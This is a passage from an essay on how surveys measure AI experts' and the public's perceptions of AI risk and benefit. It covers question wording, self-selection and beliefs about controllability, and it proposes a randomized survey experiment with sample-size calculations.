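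Even an exact ratio would be weak evidence of whether feelings distort experts' estimates. It describes how much risk counts in their overall view of AI, not how they judge the risk itself. An expert could estimate the dangers accurately and still think the benefits matter more.

The ratings are also a poor guide to what experts think about extinction. Experts gave "destroys humanity" a risk rating of 31, far below the 70 they gave AI that writes news independently. They considered extinction very unlikely (−76 for likelihood) and apparently took that into account when they rated its risk, since they presumably didn't think AI-written news would be worse than extinction. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so these averages are rough, but they show how misleading a general risk rating can be. The data also date from early 2023, according to Petrova, although the journal version, *Charting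 the AI perception gap*, came out in 2026.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts and found the experts much more optimistic about AI (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025). Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. Asked about the next 20 years, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

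These questions make people choose between benefit and harm, so they can't show whether experts who see more benefit also see less danger. The question about personal effects is also an imperfect guide to views of AI in general, because an AI expert can expect a good salary from a technology that harms other people. Members of the public also distinguish effects on themselves from effects on others. Communications of the ACM describes an earlier Pew survey in which 62% of adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. AI World suggests that the gap between experts and the public could come from different starting assumptions or from biases in both groups, and Pew's figures are compatible with either explanation.

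### How surveys ask about extinction

The best-known estimates of catastrophic AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed authors at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one question, about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

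The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. A benefit story could therefore change the mean substantially by influencing a few very worried researchers, while leaving the median at 5%. Researchers also tend to give round numbers, so many of them could become slightly less worried without changing their answer. Extreme answers can skew predicted dates too. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers who had to name a year in one question gave a mean of 2074 and a median of about 2050.

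Small changes in wording can have large effects on estimates of risk. Other researchers in the 2023 survey answered a narrower question, about extinction or loss of power caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. They gave higher estimates, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

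The wording mattered even more for predictions about automation. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is a collection of tasks. Since wording can move a forecast by 69 years, a small difference between two surveys is weak evidence of a real change in experts' opinions.

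The order of questions could also affect researchers' answers. One question in the 2023 survey asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. They therefore considered great benefits and extinction together. Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

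Many researchers therefore take both possibilities seriously. But this type of question can't measure the affect heuristic, because its percentages have to add up to 100. A researcher who raises the chance of an extremely good outcome from 20% to 30% has to lower the other outcomes by a total of ten points, whether or not feelings influence the answer.

The survey at the public event, held at Harvard University, asked about extinction first, before any questions about benefits. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likelier reasons for this difference than the order of the questions, including that the audience had chosen to attend and that AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. The wording also differed slightly, and the audience chose a range such as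 40–60% instead of giving their own number. Isolating the effect of question order would take a survey that randomises it.

Open questions produce different results. Ananya Karanam of University College London describes a survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Their answers were "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. An open question shows what comes to mind first, while a question about extinction makes even people who would otherwise have ignored it think about it.

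Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the questions. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 experts, partly through their own professional networks, and 139 got past the first page. Eleven of the 119 in the final sample described their knowledge of AI as basic. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about AI's future, or those tired of the subject may delete the invitation. Either would bias the average estimate, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias.

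### Other reasons for the link

People who see great danger and little benefit in AI seldom spend years learning to build it, which would make AI researchers more optimistic than the public on average. This self-selection could also weaken the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit among researchers. People who see great danger in AI may join the field only if they also see great benefits, while those who see little danger may join for modest ones. The field would then contain relatively many people who expect both great danger and great benefits. This could help explain the correlation of only −0.30 among Brauner and colleagues' experts, even if they rely on feeling as much as anyone else.

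Gender may explain some of the gap in perceived risk between Brauner and colleagues' AI experts and the public. Men made up 78% of the experts but only 48% of the public sample, and among the British toxicologists, women were more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 hazards as moderate or high in risk.

Financial interest could produce an inverse relationship, since people whose salary or shares depend on AI have a motive to see large benefits and small risks. British toxicologists who worked in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those at universities, and surveys in the United States and Canada found a similar pattern. In the Canadian survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, even technical judgments were associated with the toxicologists' employer, gender and general views about society.

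But toxicologists who already thought chemicals were safe may have been more willing to work for chemical companies. A single survey can't distinguish this from the influence of the job. A study that followed AI researchers as they moved between universities and companies could show whether their risk estimates change afterward. Even if the estimates did change, money might have influenced them partly by making researchers like the technology they're paid to work on.

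The most important alternative explanation may be that a belief about whether people can control AI shapes judgments of both its benefits and its risks, without any influence from feeling. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two broad camps, one that regarded AI as a tool that people can control and another that regarded it as an agent that they may be unable to control.

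Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllable AI would deserve 8 out of 10 for benefit and 3 for risk, and that uncontrollable AI would deserve 4 for benefit and 8 for risk. An expert who gives an 80% chance that AI is controllable should rate its benefit at

(0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 4) = 7.2

and its risk, by the same method, at 4.0. An expert who gives only a 30% chance should rate the benefit at 5.2 and the risk at 6.5. In a group of experts who differed only in this belief, the correlation between benefit and risk would be −1, although all of them had reasoned perfectly well.

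Beliefs about how far AI will advance can instead make judgments of benefit and risk rise together, since powerful systems may do both more good and more harm. Brauner and colleagues' survey of experts gives a little support for the link with benefit. Experts who thought the scenarios more likely also saw more benefit in them, with a correlation of 0.40. They saw slightly more risk too, but that correlation was only 0.14 and could be due to chance.

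*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This is roughly what one would expect if they had never heard the arguments and were relying on a good feeling about AI instead. However, people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and others may have looked at the field briefly, found it unconvincing and stopped reading. The survey can't show whether the lack of knowledge or the lack of concern came first.

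### An experiment on experts

A survey could test whether a benefit story changes experts' judgments of AI risk. AI researchers would be randomly assigned to read the story of the man with Castleman's disease, read a neutral text of the same length, perhaps about how a city repaired a bridge, or go straight to the questions about risk. Comparing the two reading groups would show the effect of the story's content, and comparing the neutral-text group with the group that read nothing would show whether reading anything at all changes the answers.

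Researchers should first ask participants how likely AI is to cause human extinction by a given date, then ask about one or two other specific harms. They should then ask how participants feel about AI and how likely they think it is that people will be able to control very advanced systems. Asking these questions earlier might prompt experts to think about control when they otherwise wouldn't, and so hide the effect. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who rush through the text, to avoid the problem with the Georgia State experiment.

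An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a sensible target, since short messages about AI have usually changed the public's opinions by about that much or less. The number of people needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Three groups would require 1,176 experts. Testing all three pairs of groups and adjusting for the number of tests would require about 524 per group, or 1,572 in total.

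A survey experiment with AI experts is feasible. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, enough to detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations if they had been split into three equal groups. With the same split, Pew's 1,013 experts would have been enough to detect an effect of about 0.22, and Brauner and colleagues' 119 experts would have been enough only for an effect of about 0.63.

Researchers would need fewer experts if they already had an estimate from each one. If experts' estimates before and after had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier estimate would cut the required sample by almost half, to about 200 per group. Asking for the first estimate a month before would make experts less likely to simply repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 and surveys the same experts repeatedly, would suit such a test.

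The analysis should also account for how large a change is relative to a low starting estimate. A drop from 2% to 1% moves the average as much as a drop from 51% to 50%, even though the first expert has halved their estimate and the second has hardly changed their mind. Converting the estimates to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) would treat the first change as much larger. Researchers would have to decide in advance how to handle estimates of exactly 0%, which have no log-odds.

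If the story made experts feel better about AI and lowered their estimates of the probability of extinction, while their views on control stayed the same, their feelings would be the most likely explanation. If it made AI seem easier to control, the experts might have treated the story as evidence, though their feelings could have influenced that belief too. Their estimates might also rise, since a successful drug search could be a sign of greater capability. With 392 people per group, an estimated average effect of zero would have a margin of error of 0.14 standard deviations, which would rule out an average effect as large as 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

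The experiment could also include members of the public, to test whether the story influences experts less. This would require a larger sample, because the difference between two effects is harder to measure than either effect alone. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 784 people in each of four groups: experts who read the story, experts who read the neutral text, and the same two groups for the public.
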